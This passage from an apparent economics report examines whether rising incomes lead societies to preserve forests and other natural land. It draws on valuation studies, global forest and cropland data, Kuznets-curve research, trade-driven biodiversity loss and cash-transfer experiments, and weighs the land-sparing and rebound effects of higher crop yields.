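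Differences in taste strengthen the case for keeping the forest. Drupp and colleagues prove that if people vary in how easily goods replace nature for them, their average willingness to pay is higher than the average elasticity suggests, except where goods and nature are equally plentiful. Suppose two people start with the same willingness to pay and have elasticities of 0.2 and 1. After a 1,000-fold rise in both incomes, one would pay 4 times as much and the other 1,000 times as much. Together they would pay about 500 times as much as before, compared with 63 times if both had an elasticity of 0.6. With enough growth, the total depends mainly on the people who find the forest hardest to replace, so their incomes may matter more than the average income.

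These estimates extrapolate far beyond the data. Average income in the surveys was about $38,000 a year, and 1,000 times that is $38 million. At the recent growth rate of world income, reaching that level would take about 380 years. The average willingness to pay in the sample was $164, or 0.43 percent of average income. With an elasticity of 0.59, someone with $38 million a year would pay about $9,700, a share of income 17 times smaller than today's. Perhaps people that rich would care so little, but no one has surveyed a population with incomes that high.

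The higher elasticities can't continue that far either, even if one of them is right for people today. At 2.5, a person who now offers 0.43 percent of their income would offer all of it once they were about 38 times richer. At 1.91, they would offer all of it once they were about 400 times richer.

Drupp and colleagues also question the assumption of a constant elasticity, and describe a version of the rule in which people need some minimum amount of nature. If that minimum is 80 percent of what now remains, every 1 percent lost counts as 5 percent, and their estimate of the annual rise increases from 1.7 percent to about 4 percent. This correction applies only to losses, so it adds nothing to the value of a forest whose area is fixed.

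### Hells Canyon

Long before these surveys, *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972) studied the same question at a single site. Power companies wanted to dam Hells Canyon, the deepest gorge in North America, on the Snake River in the north-western United States. The paper models a planner who divides a fixed area between preservation and development over time to maximize the present value of the benefits from both parts, minus the cost of building. In the model, investment can turn preserved land into developed land, but nothing can turn it back.

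If development were reversible, the planner could treat each year separately and develop land until the gain from one more unit just covered the building cost and the lost benefits of preservation. Because development is irreversible, the planner has to look ahead. When the best amount of developed land is going to fall, the planner should stop early, even if more development would be profitable this year, because it would soon leave too much developed land with no way to reverse it.

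Fisher and colleagues expected the value of preserving Hells Canyon to rise steadily relative to the value of damming it, much as Krutilla had argued in 1967. A dam's benefit is the money it saves compared with the next cheapest source of power. Newer plants were making that source cheaper, while demand for wild places was growing. Under these conditions, a dam that isn't worth building today never will be, so the planner should build at once or not at all.

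Without adjustment for better technology elsewhere, the dam would bring $2.9 million a year. Fishing and hunting in the undammed canyon were worth an estimated $895,000 in the first year, so a conventional comparison favoured the dam. Fisher and colleagues then calculated how large the first year's preservation benefit had to be for preservation to match the dam in present value. They used a discount rate of 9 percent and assumed that the number of visits people wanted would initially grow by 10 percent a year, while the value of a given number of visits would grow by 5 percent. The required first-year benefit was then only about $80,000. Other plausible assumptions gave figures between roughly $40,000 and $147,000.

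Preservation is worth more than the dam in this analysis only because demand is assumed to grow. After the technology adjustment, the dam's present value was $13.8 million. If preservation benefits stayed at $895,000 a year, their present value at a 9 percent discount rate would be about $9.9 million, less than the dam's. With the assumed growth, each first-year dollar of preservation benefit has a present value of about $172. Fisher and colleagues limited that growth by assuming that the canyon would be full after 20 years and that growth in demand would eventually slow to the rate of population growth.

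Hunting and fishing are uses, so none of the $895,000 is existence value. Fisher and colleagues left out the benefits they could not measure, including the canyon's value to science, and regarded their total as a lower limit. Use value was therefore enough to justify preserving the canyon in their analysis, but we can learn little from this about places that nobody visits.

The result could also reverse in an AI-driven economy. Fisher and colleagues mention that a decision to preserve can be revised if the long decline in energy costs ends. If robots fill the cheaper sites and still need more power, the benefit of damming a canyon will rise. If it rises faster than the value of keeping the canyon undammed, the best amount of development increases every year. Irreversibility then no longer gives the planner a reason to limit development, because nobody expects to want the land back.

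### Waiting to find out

The Hells Canyon model treats the future as known. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered a planner who does not know what preservation will be worth but may find out. Their argument depends on uncertainty, an irreversible loss and, as the OECD points out, an opportunity to learn.

A two-period example, with free building and no discounting, shows how it works. Panels on the hectare earn $2,000 in each period. The standing forest is worth $1,500 in the first period and either $3,500 or nothing in the second, with equal chances. Its expected value in the second period is $1,750, so the panels look better in both periods.

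| Decision | First period | Second period, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear now | $2,000 | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Keep now, then decide without learning more | $1,500 | $2,000 | $3,500 |
| Keep now, learn the forest's value, then decide | $1,500 | $2,750 | $4,250 |

In the last row, the owner keeps the forest if it turns out to be worth $3,500 and otherwise builds panels worth $2,000, for an average of $2,750. Clearing now gives up that choice. The $750 difference between the last two rows is called quasi-option value, the value of being able to learn before deciding. It exceeds the $500 lost by waiting, so the owner should wait. The forest still has a 50% chance of being cleared in the second period, so this argument supports delay, not permanent protection.

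The owner in this example does not dislike risk. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) shows that the result arises only because choosing after the facts are known is, on average, at least as good as choosing before. But the owner must be able to learn those facts without developing the land. If clearing the land were the only way to discover its value, waiting would teach the owner nothing.

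Fisher and Hanemann apply the idea to a mountain area in the Mexican state of Jalisco, where a search had found a wild perennial relative of maize that resists several diseases. Using partly hypothetical numbers, they give preservation a 25 percent chance of leading to a cheaper crop, and estimate expected future benefits of $0.76 billion for preservation and $3.11 billion for development. The quasi-option value is still $0.33 billion, so clearing the land now makes sense only if its immediate benefits exceed those of preservation by more than that amount.

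Quasi-option value could be large for natural land in a fast-growing economy, because estimates of how much more people would pay for it as they get richer differ widely. If the true income elasticity is 0.59, much of the forest may be worth more as a site for solar panels after 1,000-fold growth. If it is higher, clearing the forest could be a very expensive mistake. Someone who keeps the forest for now can still choose either use later.

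Waiting also delays the payoff, though, and a delayed payoff is worth less when growth is fast. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, gives the example of an irreversible project that costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal chances. Going ahead immediately is worth 1 on average. Waiting to learn the outcome and going ahead only if it is good is worth 1.5 times the discount factor, which is today's value of 1 received after the wait. So waiting is better only if the discount factor is above two-thirds. At the 9 percent rate used for Hells Canyon, the longest worthwhile wait is nearly five years. If investors could instead double their money every year by building robots, it would be about seven months.

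That calculation discounts everything at the same rate, which would undervalue the forest. If people's incomes also doubled every year, the relative price rule with an elasticity of 0.59 would raise the value of a standing forest by about half each year. Its future benefits would then lose only about a quarter of their present value for each year of delay, while a fixed income from panels would lose half. AI could speed up some of the learning as well, for instance by surveying the species in a forest within weeks. Learning what people with 1,000 times today's income will want would be harder to speed up, because nobody has yet lived in a society that rich.

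## Comparisons across countries and over time: do richer societies keep natural land?

Average income rose about tenfold between 1820 and 2010. *Tipping point dynamics in global land use* (Taylor and Rising, 2021) compares that growth with maps of land use going back to 1780. If people want more nature as they get richer, and want it enough to outbid farmers and loggers, the effect should be visible by now, and to some extent it is. Forest has been growing back in many rich countries for decades, and most clearing now happens in poorer ones. The evidence that wealth brings back what earlier growth destroyed is much weaker.

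### The record up to 2025

The Food and Agriculture Organization of the United Nations (FAO) publishes a Global Forest Resources Assessment every five years, using figures that governments send in. The 2025 edition counts 4.14 billion hectares of forest, or 32 percent of the world's land. According to UN-REDD's *Global deforestation slows, but forests remain under pressure, FAO report shows* (2025), people cleared 17.6 million hectares a year in the 1990s and 10.9 million a year between 2015 and 2025. New forest offset part of this, so the net loss was 10.7 million hectares a year in the 1990s and 4.1 million in the latest decade.

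The improvement has not been steady. Our World in Data's *Track how forests are changing around the world* uses the same FAO data and puts the net loss for 2020–2025 at around 5 million hectares a year, including 3.3 million in Brazil. Since the decade's average was lower, the net loss in 2015–2020 must have been a little over 3 million a year. New forest is also appearing more slowly, at 6.8 million hectares a year compared with 9.9 million in 2000–2015.

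Dwyer (2025), in *UN report*, writes that 88 percent of deforestation since 1990 took place in the tropics. But countries do not divide neatly into poor ones that lose forest and rich ones that gain it. The table uses Dwyer's figures for the five countries that together hold more than half of the world's forest.

| Country | Earlier net change (thousand hectares a year) | Net change, 2015–2025 (thousand hectares a year) |
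|---|---|---|
| Brazil | −5,800 (1990–2000) | −2,900 |
| China | +2,200 (2000–2015) | +1,700 |
| Russia | +80 (1990–2000) | +942 |
| Canada | +513 (2000–2015) | +83 |
| United States | +437 (2000–2015) | −120 |

The United States, the richest of the five, has gone from gaining forest to losing it. Europe is the only region where deforestation has increased since the 1990s, though the rise was small, from 126,000 to 145,000 hectares a year. Wildfires, insects and extreme weather also increasingly threaten forests, so a rich country can lose forest even when no one there wants to use the land for something else.

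Farming takes up even more land than forest does, covering 4.8 billion hectares in 2023, according to FAO's *Land statistics 2001–2023. Global, regional and country trends* (2025). The FAO reports elsewhere that crops grow on about 12 percent of the world's land and that meadows and pastures make up another quarter. Since 2001, cropland has grown by 78 million hectares, while meadows and pastures have shrunk by 150 million. Cropland grew by 75 million hectares in Africa, 25 million in South America and 20 million in South-East Asia, but shrank by 25 million in North America.

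Taylor and Rising divide countries into three equal groups by income. Farmland peaked around 1960 in the richest group and around 2000 in the middle group. In the poorest group it is still expanding, though much more slowly than before 1960. Estoque, Dasgupta and colleagues (2022), in *Spatiotemporal pattern of global forest change over the past 60 years*, found a similar split for forest. Between 1960 and 2019 the world lost 437 million hectares of forest, mainly in lower-income tropical countries, and gained 356 million, mainly in higher-income countries outside the tropics.

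The datasets differ on the recent trend, however. In the one that Estoque and colleagues used, which reconstructs past land use partly by modelling, net forest loss has accelerated since about 1990. In the FAO's figures, it has slowed. The two datasets measure forest differently and may also define it differently. The FAO also warns against comparing different editions of its assessment, because governments revise their figures for past years.

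### The forest transition

Woodland covered about 5 percent of Scotland in 1900, after centuries of felling and grazing. Today it covers almost a fifth. Geographers call this shift from net forest loss to net gain a forest transition. In the usual account, a country starts with plenty of forest and little clearing. Clearing then speeds up, slows when much of the forest is gone, and gives way to regrowth or planting. Much of Europe and North America went through this in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, and China, India and Vietnam have done so more recently.

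Poor countries can also shift from losing forest to gaining it. India and Vietnam are among the six countries that gained the most forest between 1960 and 2019, according to Estoque and colleagues. Vietnam began a national reforestation programme in the early 1990s, when it was still very poor. The shift can reverse, as it has in the United States since 2015.

Countries that have had a forest transition can also differ widely in how much forest they have kept. One that stops losing forest when half its land is wooded has kept ten times as large a share as one that stops at 5 percent. In Scotland, most of the increase in woodland consists of conifers that the state and private landowners planted for timber. The definition of natural land used here excludes plantations, so Scotland has regained much less natural land than woodland.

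### The environmental Kuznets curve

In the 1950s the economist Simon Kuznets proposed that inequality first rises and then falls as a country develops. In the early 1990s other economists suggested that environmental damage follows the same path, which they named the environmental Kuznets curve. One optimist, Wilfred Beckerman, wrote in 1992 that in most countries the "best - and probably the only" way to get a decent environment was to become rich.

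To test this for forests, researchers usually estimate an equation such as

log F = a + b log y + c (log y)² + other factors,

where F is forest cover, y is income per head, and the other factors include things like population growth. If b is negative and c is positive, richer countries have less forest up to a certain income and more forest beyond it. The turning point is at

y* = exp(−b / 2c).

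Choumert, Combes Motel and Dakpo (2012), in *The environmental Kuznets curve for deforestation*, gathered 631 estimates of this kind from 71 studies. They counted an estimate as showing the curve if both coefficients had the expected sign and were statistically significant at the 10 percent level. One-third of the estimates met this standard, and only 17 percent did at the 1 percent level. The published version, *Is the environmental Kuznets curve for deforestation a threatened theory?*, uses 547 estimates from 69 studies.

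If forest and income were unrelated, sound tests at the 10 percent level would find a curve by chance at most about one time in twenty, well below a third. But the tests may not have been sound. Some studies contributed dozens of overlapping estimates, and David Stern, a prominent critic, has called most of this literature econometrically weak. Choumert and colleagues found that the chance of finding a curve rose with the year of publication until about 2001 and then fell. It was also about 40 percentage points lower for estimates that allowed deforestation in one country to affect its neighbours, although only about 20 of the 631 did so.

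Rich and poor countries also have different soils and terrain, which could produce a curve even if income had no effect. *Economic Development and Forest Cover*, by Crespo Cuaresma, Danylo and colleagues, addresses this by comparing forest cover on the two sides of national borders. Using satellite data for 2005, they compared land of the same altitude, slope and soil type within 50 kilometres of the border, for 189 pairs of neighbouring countries.

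Income was the most reliable predictor of the difference in forest. Their main estimates of b and c, −0.448 and 0.0261, imply a turning point of about $5,300 per head, close to the $5,500 they report and to Guatemala's income at the time. The coefficients in the other versions of their equation give turning points between about $4,200 and $6,700. Going from the income of the Democratic Republic of Congo, the lowest in the sample, to that of Guatemala is associated with about 25 percent less forest.

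The recovery beyond that point is much less certain. The equation predicts that the richest countries have about 10 percent more forest than those near the turning point, but the estimate is imprecise. Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues also fitted two straight lines that meet at a threshold, which they estimated at about $9,200. Above it, they found no clear relationship between income and forest. They therefore claim evidence for "at least half" of a Kuznets curve, in which growth stops reducing forest but does not restore it. Even the levelling off is doubtful in this version, because the slopes of the two lines differ by less than the margin of error of either slope.

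Income and the other variables together explain less than 8 percent of the variation between the two sides of borders. Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues also had to assume that a country's average income describes its border region, which may be far from the capital and much poorer. All the forest data come from a single year, so the researchers could not track any country as it grew richer, and Congo may not follow Guatemala's path.

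Taylor and Rising divided the world into squares about 55 kilometres wide and tracked land use in each one, decade by decade, from 1780 to 2010. Cropland expands as a country's income rises to about $5,000 per head (in 2011 dollars) and then shrinks, and the loss of natural land peaks at around the same income. The pattern is similar before and after 1945 and appears in every region except Europe and the Middle East, where heavy farm subsidies may have distorted it.

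They then sorted the squares into typical states, such as early settlement or dense population, and estimated the chance of moving from one state to another in each decade. In rich countries, squares in half of the states were more likely to gain natural or protected land than to lose it. In poor and middle-income countries, this was true of only one state in each income group. Pasture was hard to reverse, and 79 percent of the squares that entered a pasture state, or a state leading directly to it, never left.

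Taylor and Rising find a recovery, while Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues find at most an end to the decline. Part of the disagreement may come from what they measured. Taylor and Rising count all land except crops, pasture and towns as natural, including tree plantations, and cropland can shrink without forest replacing it. Their data also stop in 2010, after deforestation in the Amazon had been falling for several years. By 2021, deforestation there had risen again to more than a million hectares a year.

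*Denial and Misconceptions about Tropical Deforestation*, a more recent paper, goes further and calls it a misconception that deforestation declines as countries become wealthier. It argues that the trend in Europe and North America is local and depends partly on imports. This is a fair objection to anyone who expects the tropics to repeat European history automatically, but it applies less to the finding of Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues, whom the paper cites for the misconception, because they were already sceptical about the recovery.

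### Old forest or only tree cover?

The FAO reports naturally regenerating and planted forest separately. Naturally regenerating forest, which includes ancient woods and young trees on abandoned fields, shrank by 324 million hectares between 1990 and 2025. Total forest area fell by only about 200 million hectares because planted forest grew by roughly 120 million. In the totals, planting therefore offset more than a third of the loss of naturally regenerating forest. Planted forest now covers 312 million hectares, or about 8 percent of all forest.

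Primary forest, meaning native forest with no clear signs of human activity, covers at least 1.18 billion hectares. The world is still losing it, though at half the rate of the early 2000s. New forest elsewhere can't make up for this loss within the lifetimes of people alive now. A country that fells a hectare of 400-year-old trees and plants two hectares of saplings will report a net gain of one hectare of forest.

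UN-REDD reports that naturally regenerating forest increased in Europe over the last decade, which is closer to what the hopeful reading predicts than growth in plantations would be. But Taylor and Rising point out that forest that regrows on abandoned farmland does not necessarily regain the species and ecological health of the original forest. Estoque and colleagues attribute a large part of the forest gains in the United States, Australia and China to plantations, along with the abandonment of farmland.

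This matters more for existence value than for most uses. A plantation can supply timber, store carbon and give people somewhere to walk their dogs, but it doesn't replace the old forest for someone who wanted that forest to continue existing.

### Grassland, wetland and species

Forest gets most of the attention partly because it is easy to recognize from space and governments already report on it. Other natural land is harder to track. The FAO's land statistics have separate categories for crops, permanent meadows and pastures, and forest, but group everything else, from deserts and glaciers to cities, as "other land". So if a developer drains a treeless marsh and builds an airport on it, the area is still counted as "other land".

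The decline of 150 million hectares in meadows and pastures is similarly ambiguous. Some of that land may have returned to nature, but people may have ploughed some of it for crops and planted trees on some. The figure therefore can't show that natural grassland is recovering, and the finding that land rarely stops being pasture suggests that any recovery is slow.

Comparisons limited to forest leave out much of the natural land lost to grazing and crops. Historically, grazing replaced more natural land than crops did. New ploughs in the late nineteenth century let farmers convert huge areas of deep-rooted grassland to crops. Taylor and Rising found that natural land shrank most in former colonies, including Australia, South Africa and countries in the Americas. Several of these countries are now rich.

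Forests can expand at the expense of other kinds of nature. In the 1980s, investors drained parts of the Flow Country, a large peat bog in northern Scotland, and planted them with conifers. The plantations counted towards Scotland's forest recovery. According to Damania and colleagues' figures, wetlands also cost far more to restore than forests.

Forest area is also only a rough measure of how species are faring. Molotoks (2023), in *Focus on deforestation obscures wider risks to biodiversity*, reports that habitat loss caused by farming affects about 80 percent of threatened land mammals and birds. Some of those species live in savanna or other open country that laws against deforestation may not cover. One hectare of forest may also contain many more rare species than another, so forest gains in cool countries do not make up for equal losses in the tropics.

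### Clearing abroad

A rich country can spare its own forest by importing soya, beef and timber from land cleared abroad. Alex Wiebe and David Wilcove of Princeton University measured this for 24 developed countries in a 2025 *Nature* study. According to the World Economic Forum (2025), they combined trade data with satellite maps of deforestation and maps of where more than 7,500 forest-dependent species live. The data, which cover 2001 to 2015, let them link each country's imports to the deforestation behind them and to the species that lost habitat.

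EcoWatch reports that the 24 countries' imports caused just over 13 percent of the worldwide range loss of forest-dependent vertebrates. On average, these countries did 15 times as much damage abroad as at home, and 18 of them did more damage abroad. The United States alone accounted for 3 percent, according to Mongabay's *Rich nations fuel global biodiversity loss at disproportionate scale, study finds* (2025). Wiebe told Mongabay that the researchers had expected a lot of outsourced damage, but not so much relative to the damage at home.

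These imports caused 13 percent of the loss, so the other 87 percent had other causes. The ratio of 15 is high partly because some of these countries now clear little forest at home and have fewer forest species to harm. Critics think the study overestimates the damage done through trade, and *Reply to: Overestimating outsourced biodiversity loss may misguide policy* (2026) responds to them in *Nature*.

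Other research supports the direction of the result, if not its exact size. Using data for 2011, *Impacts of the global food system on terrestrial biodiversity* found that the United States, Britain, Germany, Japan and China were all net importers of biodiversity loss from farmland. Counting hectares is not enough to measure this loss. The paper also found that exports from two large regions, one in Latin America and one in Asia and the Pacific, used similar areas of land, but the Latin American exports did about four times as much harm when rare species were given more weight.

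For some products the share is much larger. *Oil crop supply chains drive rising global biodiversity loss* estimates that 54 percent of the biodiversity damage from oil crops such as soya fell outside the consuming region in 2020. The share was 86 percent for North America, 79 percent for the European Union and 77 percent for China. Tropical regions bore about 70 percent of all outsourced damage.

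Domestic demand still matters a great deal in countries that are losing forest. *Trade induced extinction risk footprints by European financial institutions* classified 164 countries by what mainly drove their contribution to extinction risk in 2019. The main driver was imports for 74 countries, exports for 23, and domestic consumption for the other 67, including Brazil, Indonesia and Madagascar. Singh and Persson (2026), in *Global patterns of commodity-driven deforestation and associated carbon emissions*, found that the staple crops rice, maize and cassava contribute substantially to deforestation but have been largely overlooked in monitoring.

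Taylor and Rising provide some evidence against the outsourcing explanation. If rich countries had moved their farming abroad, those that gave up the most cropland should have increased their food imports the most. Between 1960 and 2010 they did not, and European imports grew relatively little while European cropland shrank considerably. But this test covers only cereals and oilseeds, and it compares quantities of food with hectares of cropland without measuring what lived on the land that produced the imports. A country could grow most of its food on fewer fields and still import enough beef, timber and palm oil to do more harm abroad than at home. Together, the two findings suggest that imports are not the main reason rich countries use less cropland, but that the improvement at home overstates the benefit to nature as a whole.

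Returning farmland to nature can reduce biodiversity overall, depending on where it is done. The University of Cambridge describes an estimate of what would happen if Britain returned a sizeable area of arable farmland to nature. Production would move to countries such as Australia and Ukraine, which have more species to lose, and the damage there could be five times the benefit in Britain. Returning the same area of Brazilian soya fields to nature would instead bring local gains around five times the harm elsewhere.

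Trade will probably become more important as tropical countries export more. Princeton University's *Trading Extinction?* reports on a later model by Wiebe, Wilcove and others, which suggests that rising exports could soon cause a steep rise in extinctions. Outsourcing also has a limit that matters for an AI-driven economy. A country can import food instead of clearing its own land, but the world as a whole cannot. If demand for land rose everywhere at once, rich countries could no longer rely on land cleared abroad to relieve the pressure on their own forests.

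### From a pattern to its cause

In these comparisons, cropland tends to stop growing as countries pass middle incomes, and forest tends to shrink more slowly or not at all. It is much harder to show that income is responsible, because clearing forest for farms can itself make a country richer. Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues checked for this by using the death rates of colonial settlers to predict which countries became rich, since modern forest cover can't have affected those deaths. The results held, but for only 81 pairs of countries, and settlers' deaths might also have affected forests in ways unrelated to income.

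Past clearing also complicates the comparison. Countries that grew rich early had often cleared their best farmland already, so forest loss might have slowed there because little land worth clearing was left. Estoque and colleagues also grouped countries by their income in about 2016. A country that was poor in 1960 and rich by 2016 therefore counts as rich throughout, which makes it difficult to tell whether its forest returned before or after it grew rich.

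Above all, these studies can't separate explicit protection from emergent preference, because returning forest looks the same in the data whatever caused it. Rich countries have more money to protect land by law, and their citizens may care more about it, but their farmers may also have abandoned poor fields because city jobs paid better.

Extending the curve to much higher incomes gives absurd results. In the data behind Taylor and Rising's curve, 99.8 percent of observations are below $60,000 per head. If a country with that income became 1,000 times richer and the main equation of Crespo Cuaresma and colleagues still held, it would have nearly ten times as much forest as a similar country at the turning point. If the country at the turning point were one-third forest, the richer one would need forest covering more than three times its land area. The other fitted version, with no clear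 effect of income above $9,200, avoids this result but is not evidence that forest would stay level after such growth. Both versions describe economies in which farming was the main competing use of land, and neither includes a use such as solar power for a rapidly growing population of robots.

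## Natural experiments and models: why land is spared when incomes rise

Across countries, cropland stops growing and forest loss slows as incomes rise. Any of four causes could produce this pattern, and all four become more likely as a country grows richer. When farmers on a poor hillside give up their fields and the woods grow back, the farmers may have left for jobs in town that now pay much better. New seed on the plain below may produce so much grain that nobody needs the hill's harvest. People may have reached the point where they want no more food, however rich they become. Or they may have wanted the woods back, and voted or paid for them.

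People want the woods only in the last case. In the other three, land is spared by accident, without explicit protection or emergent preference, and the trees are safe only until some use of the hill becomes profitable again. To separate the causes, economists look for places where incomes, wages or yields changed for reasons unrelated to forests.

### Cash transfers in Mexico and Indonesia

Government payments to poor families sometimes create something close to an experiment, because eligibility doesn't depend on forests. Mexico's Oportunidades programme paid poor families whose children attended school and had regular health checks, and raised their incomes by about a third. A village qualified if it scored above a cutoff on a poverty index. *The Ecological Footprint of Poverty Alleviation* (Alix-Garcia, McIntosh and colleagues, 2013) uses that cutoff to estimate the programme's effect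 on deforestation. Villages just above and below it should differ in little except the money, so a sudden jump in deforestation at the cutoff is probably an effect of the programme.

The researchers matched satellite data on deforestation between 2000 and 2003 to 58,587 villages with at least ten hectares of forest. Among villages below the cutoff, 4.9 percent lost any forest. The programme raised the chance of losing forest by 1.8 to 3.8 percentage points, depending on how they ran the analysis. In villages with some clearing, it raised the share of land cleared by 15 to 33 percent. The margins of error are wide. However, forest cover in 1994, before the programme began, shows no jump at the cutoff, and the researchers found no effect when they repeated the test with false cutoffs.

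A pilot of the programme helps to explain the result. The government chose 320 of 506 villages at random to start early. Eligible families there ate beef on 29 percent more days and drank milk on 23 percent more. Cattle need much more land than beans do. The families did not keep significantly more cows themselves, but where roads were scarce, neighbours too well off to qualify did. The eligible families did not add rooms to their homes, which Alix-Garcia and colleagues would have taken as a sign of demand for timber.

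Deforestation also rose clearly only where roads were scarce. The extra beef could still have caused clearing elsewhere. Suppose ten villages share a market and supply it equally. When one of them receives money, only a tenth of the extra clearing happens on its own land. The rest is spread across villages with and without the programme, so comparing the two groups misses it. In general, if η villages share a market, the comparison measures only 1/η of the total effect. Alix-Garcia and colleagues calculated that the average village's extra beef and milk would need about 20 times as much land as the extra clearing they measured, though much of that land would probably not have been forest.

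The Mexican result is also a reason for caution about treating the environmental Kuznets curve as causal. Across all the villages, deforestation was highest at middling levels of poverty and lower among the better off. The villages near the cutoff were already on the better-off side of the peak. If the curve described the effect of income on forests, more money should have reduced clearing there, but clearing increased.

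*Conditional cash transfers to alleviate poverty also reduced deforestation in Indonesia* (Ferraro and Simorangkir 2022, first published in 2020) found the opposite effect. Indonesia's programme makes quarterly payments to mothers in poor households, worth 15 to 20 percent of the households' consumption. The government introduced it gradually from 2007, so villages it had not yet reached show what would have happened without the money. This comparison is valid if the order in which villages joined was as good as random after allowing for weather and lasting differences between villages.

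According to Mongabay (2020), the study covered 7,468 forested villages in 15 provinces between 2008 and 2012, and the programme reduced their forest loss by an average of 30 percent. Nearly half of the reduction was in primary forest. The effect was almost as large as the typical effect of schemes that pay people specifically to conserve nature.

The payments seem to have worked as insurance. When the rains come late and the harvest is poor, a family can clear forest to make up the lost income, but it has less need to if it receives a guaranteed payment. The programme reduced deforestation most in years with bad rainfall. It also worked better in villages with good access to markets, where people could buy things they would otherwise have got by clearing forest.

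The results differ partly because the studies measured different people. Ferraro and Simorangkir point out that the Mexican method captures the effect only near the cutoff, among the least poor eligible villages. A family there may spend extra money on beef, while a poorer family uses it to get through a bad season. Simorangkir also told Mongabay that Indonesia imports most of its beef and has no cattle industry on the Latin American scale. But a comparison of Indonesian villages can't detect any land cleared abroad to produce that beef.

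In Indonesia the payments removed a reason to clear the forest, but neither study found that people with more money wanted to keep it. The benefit may therefore not outlast the payments. Ferraro and Simorangkir calculated that the carbon savings alone could be worth ten times the programme's cost if families never cleared the forest, but only about equal to it if they cleared the forest as soon as the payments ended. The insurance effect would also be weaker in a rich country, where few people need to fell trees to survive a bad harvest.

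### Demand for wood in India

India's longer record points to a fifth cause. In *Economic Growth and the Rise of Forests*, Foster and Rosenzweig (2002) argue that India's forests grew because people wanted more wood. In satellite images of land around a national sample of villages, forest cover rose from just over 10 percent in 1971 to more than 24 percent in 1999. Foster and Rosenzweig combined the images with household surveys and census records for about 250 villages, and compared each village with itself over time so that permanent differences between villages in soil or climate would not distort the results.

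Tariffs kept wood imports below 1 percent of consumption, so nearly all of India's wood came from its own forests. As incomes rose, households spent more on fuel and were more likely to buy wooden furniture, books and newspapers. Firewood also became more expensive relative to other goods. If forests had grown for an unrelated reason, such as a conservation campaign, the extra supply should have made firewood cheaper. Villages where spending on fuel rose fastest also gained the most forest. In a Brown University account (2002), Rosenzweig explains that forest owners responded to the demand because they "reaped at least part of the reward" from selling trees.

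Foster and Rosenzweig also tested whether forests grew simply because richer people wanted more nature. Between 1980 and 1995, faster income growth went with faster forest growth in 23 developing countries that traded little. In 35 countries that traded a lot, there was no clear relationship. If a growing love of forests had been the reason, forests should have grown with income in both groups, because countries can't import wooded scenery as they can timber.

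This is reasonable evidence that a wish for nature did not drive forest growth in poor countries over those 15 years, but much weaker evidence about rich ones. Trade can also encourage clearing for export, so in the countries that traded more, clearing might have hidden a growing wish to keep forests.

More trees also did not necessarily mean more natural land. The satellite measure records how green an area is and does not distinguish old woods from plantations. Foster and Rosenzweig report that in the state of Uttar Pradesh, people cleared more than half of the natural forest between 1960 and 1990 to plant faster-growing eucalyptus. They conclude that restrictions on forest use may be justified where people value natural forest or a variety of trees, not just the number of trees.

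The Indian and Mexican results are compatible. Higher incomes increase demand for both wood and food, and the effect on forests depends partly on which demand grows faster and who can profit from growing trees. Mexican families bought more beef and milk but showed no sign of buying more timber.

### When labour becomes expensive

Suppose a hectare of good land produces $2,000 of grain a year, a hectare of poor land produces $1,000, and each takes 20 days of work. At a wage of $30 a day, labour costs $600 per hectare and both are profitable to farm. At $60 a day, labour costs $1,200 per hectare, so the farmer gives up the poor one. Rising wages can therefore return land to nature, starting with the least productive land, even if nobody cares about nature.

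New England is the classic example. Its forest shrank by half after 1790, then grew back over low-value pasture, and by 1990 it covered more land than in 1790. Foster (2005), in *A Review of 10 Years of Work on Economic Growth*, attributes the regrowth to falling returns from farming as labour costs changed, an explanation that goes back to Roger Sedjo. This is an interpretation of history, not an experiment. Cheap grain from the Midwest also reached New England then, so better land elsewhere probably explains part of the regrowth.

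Foster and Rosenzweig could test the idea more directly in India, because wages there differed from village to village. Where farm wages rose, people cultivated less land, but the forest did not grow. One possible reason is that cutting and collecting wood also takes a lot of labour, so higher wages make forest products more expensive to produce. In China, *Remittance from migrants reinforces forest recovery for China’s reforestation policy* connects forest recovery with the money that migrants send home. Migration also takes workers off the land, so it is hard to tell whether the money or the loss of labour matters more.

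Abandoned farmland often returns to farming within a few decades, long before old forest could grow on it. Nobody has promised to leave it alone, so a rise in crop prices can be enough to bring farmers back, as could robots that made farm labour cheap. American farmers have recently been expanding onto new land, and *Cropland expansion in the United States produces marginal yields* concludes that the new fields yield relatively little and do a lot of harm to wildlife.

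National farmland totals can hide where farming has moved. Polasky, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Reversing the great degradation of nature*, point out that farmers in many countries have cleared natural habitat while abandoning older fields. In the short to medium term, the clearing harms nature much more than the abandoned fields help it.

### Higher yields can spare land or clear it

The argument that higher yields save forests is named after Norman Borlaug, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for his work on high-yielding wheat. If each hectare produces twice as much food and people eat the same amount, farmers need only half the land. The objection is that higher yields also make farming more profitable, so farmers may clear land that was not worth farming before. Economists call this a rebound effect, or the Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who noticed that more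 efficient steam engines led Britain to burn more coal.

There is good evidence that making farms more productive can slow deforestation in some cases and speed it up in others. *Deforestation*, a research review by Costa, Hsiao and colleagues (2025), describes a programme in Uganda that taught small farmers better techniques. Abman and colleagues compared places on either side of the boundary that decided which villages were eligible, and found that the training reduced deforestation by 14 percent in the short run. In Brazil, Carreira and colleagues found that after farmers began using genetically engineered soy seeds in 2003, forest disappeared faster in the municipalities that stood to gain most from them.

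Which effect wins depends on how strongly buyers respond to lower prices, a condition that Costa and colleagues take from Farrokhi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Deforestation*, a model of world trade and forests. A simple version shows why. Let ε be the elasticity of demand, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. Suppose that farming a hectare costs the same as before and that the price of a tonne falls in line with the cost of growing it. If yields rise by a factor of Y, people buy Y^ε times as much. The land needed is the quantity divided by the yield, so it changes by a factor of

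Y^ε / Y = Y^(ε − 1).

Higher yields reduce the land farmers need if ε is below 1 and increase it if ε is above 1. When yields double, farmers need 38 percent less land if ε is 0.3 and 41 percent more if it is 1.5.

A village that grows maize for its own use will not eat twice as much if its harvest doubles. A Brazilian soy farmer sells to the whole world and can double production without much effect on the price, so demand for that farmer's soy is very elastic even if the world's demand for food is not. Brazil's large soy farms also had subsidized credit to expand, while many small farmers cannot borrow enough to clear much land.

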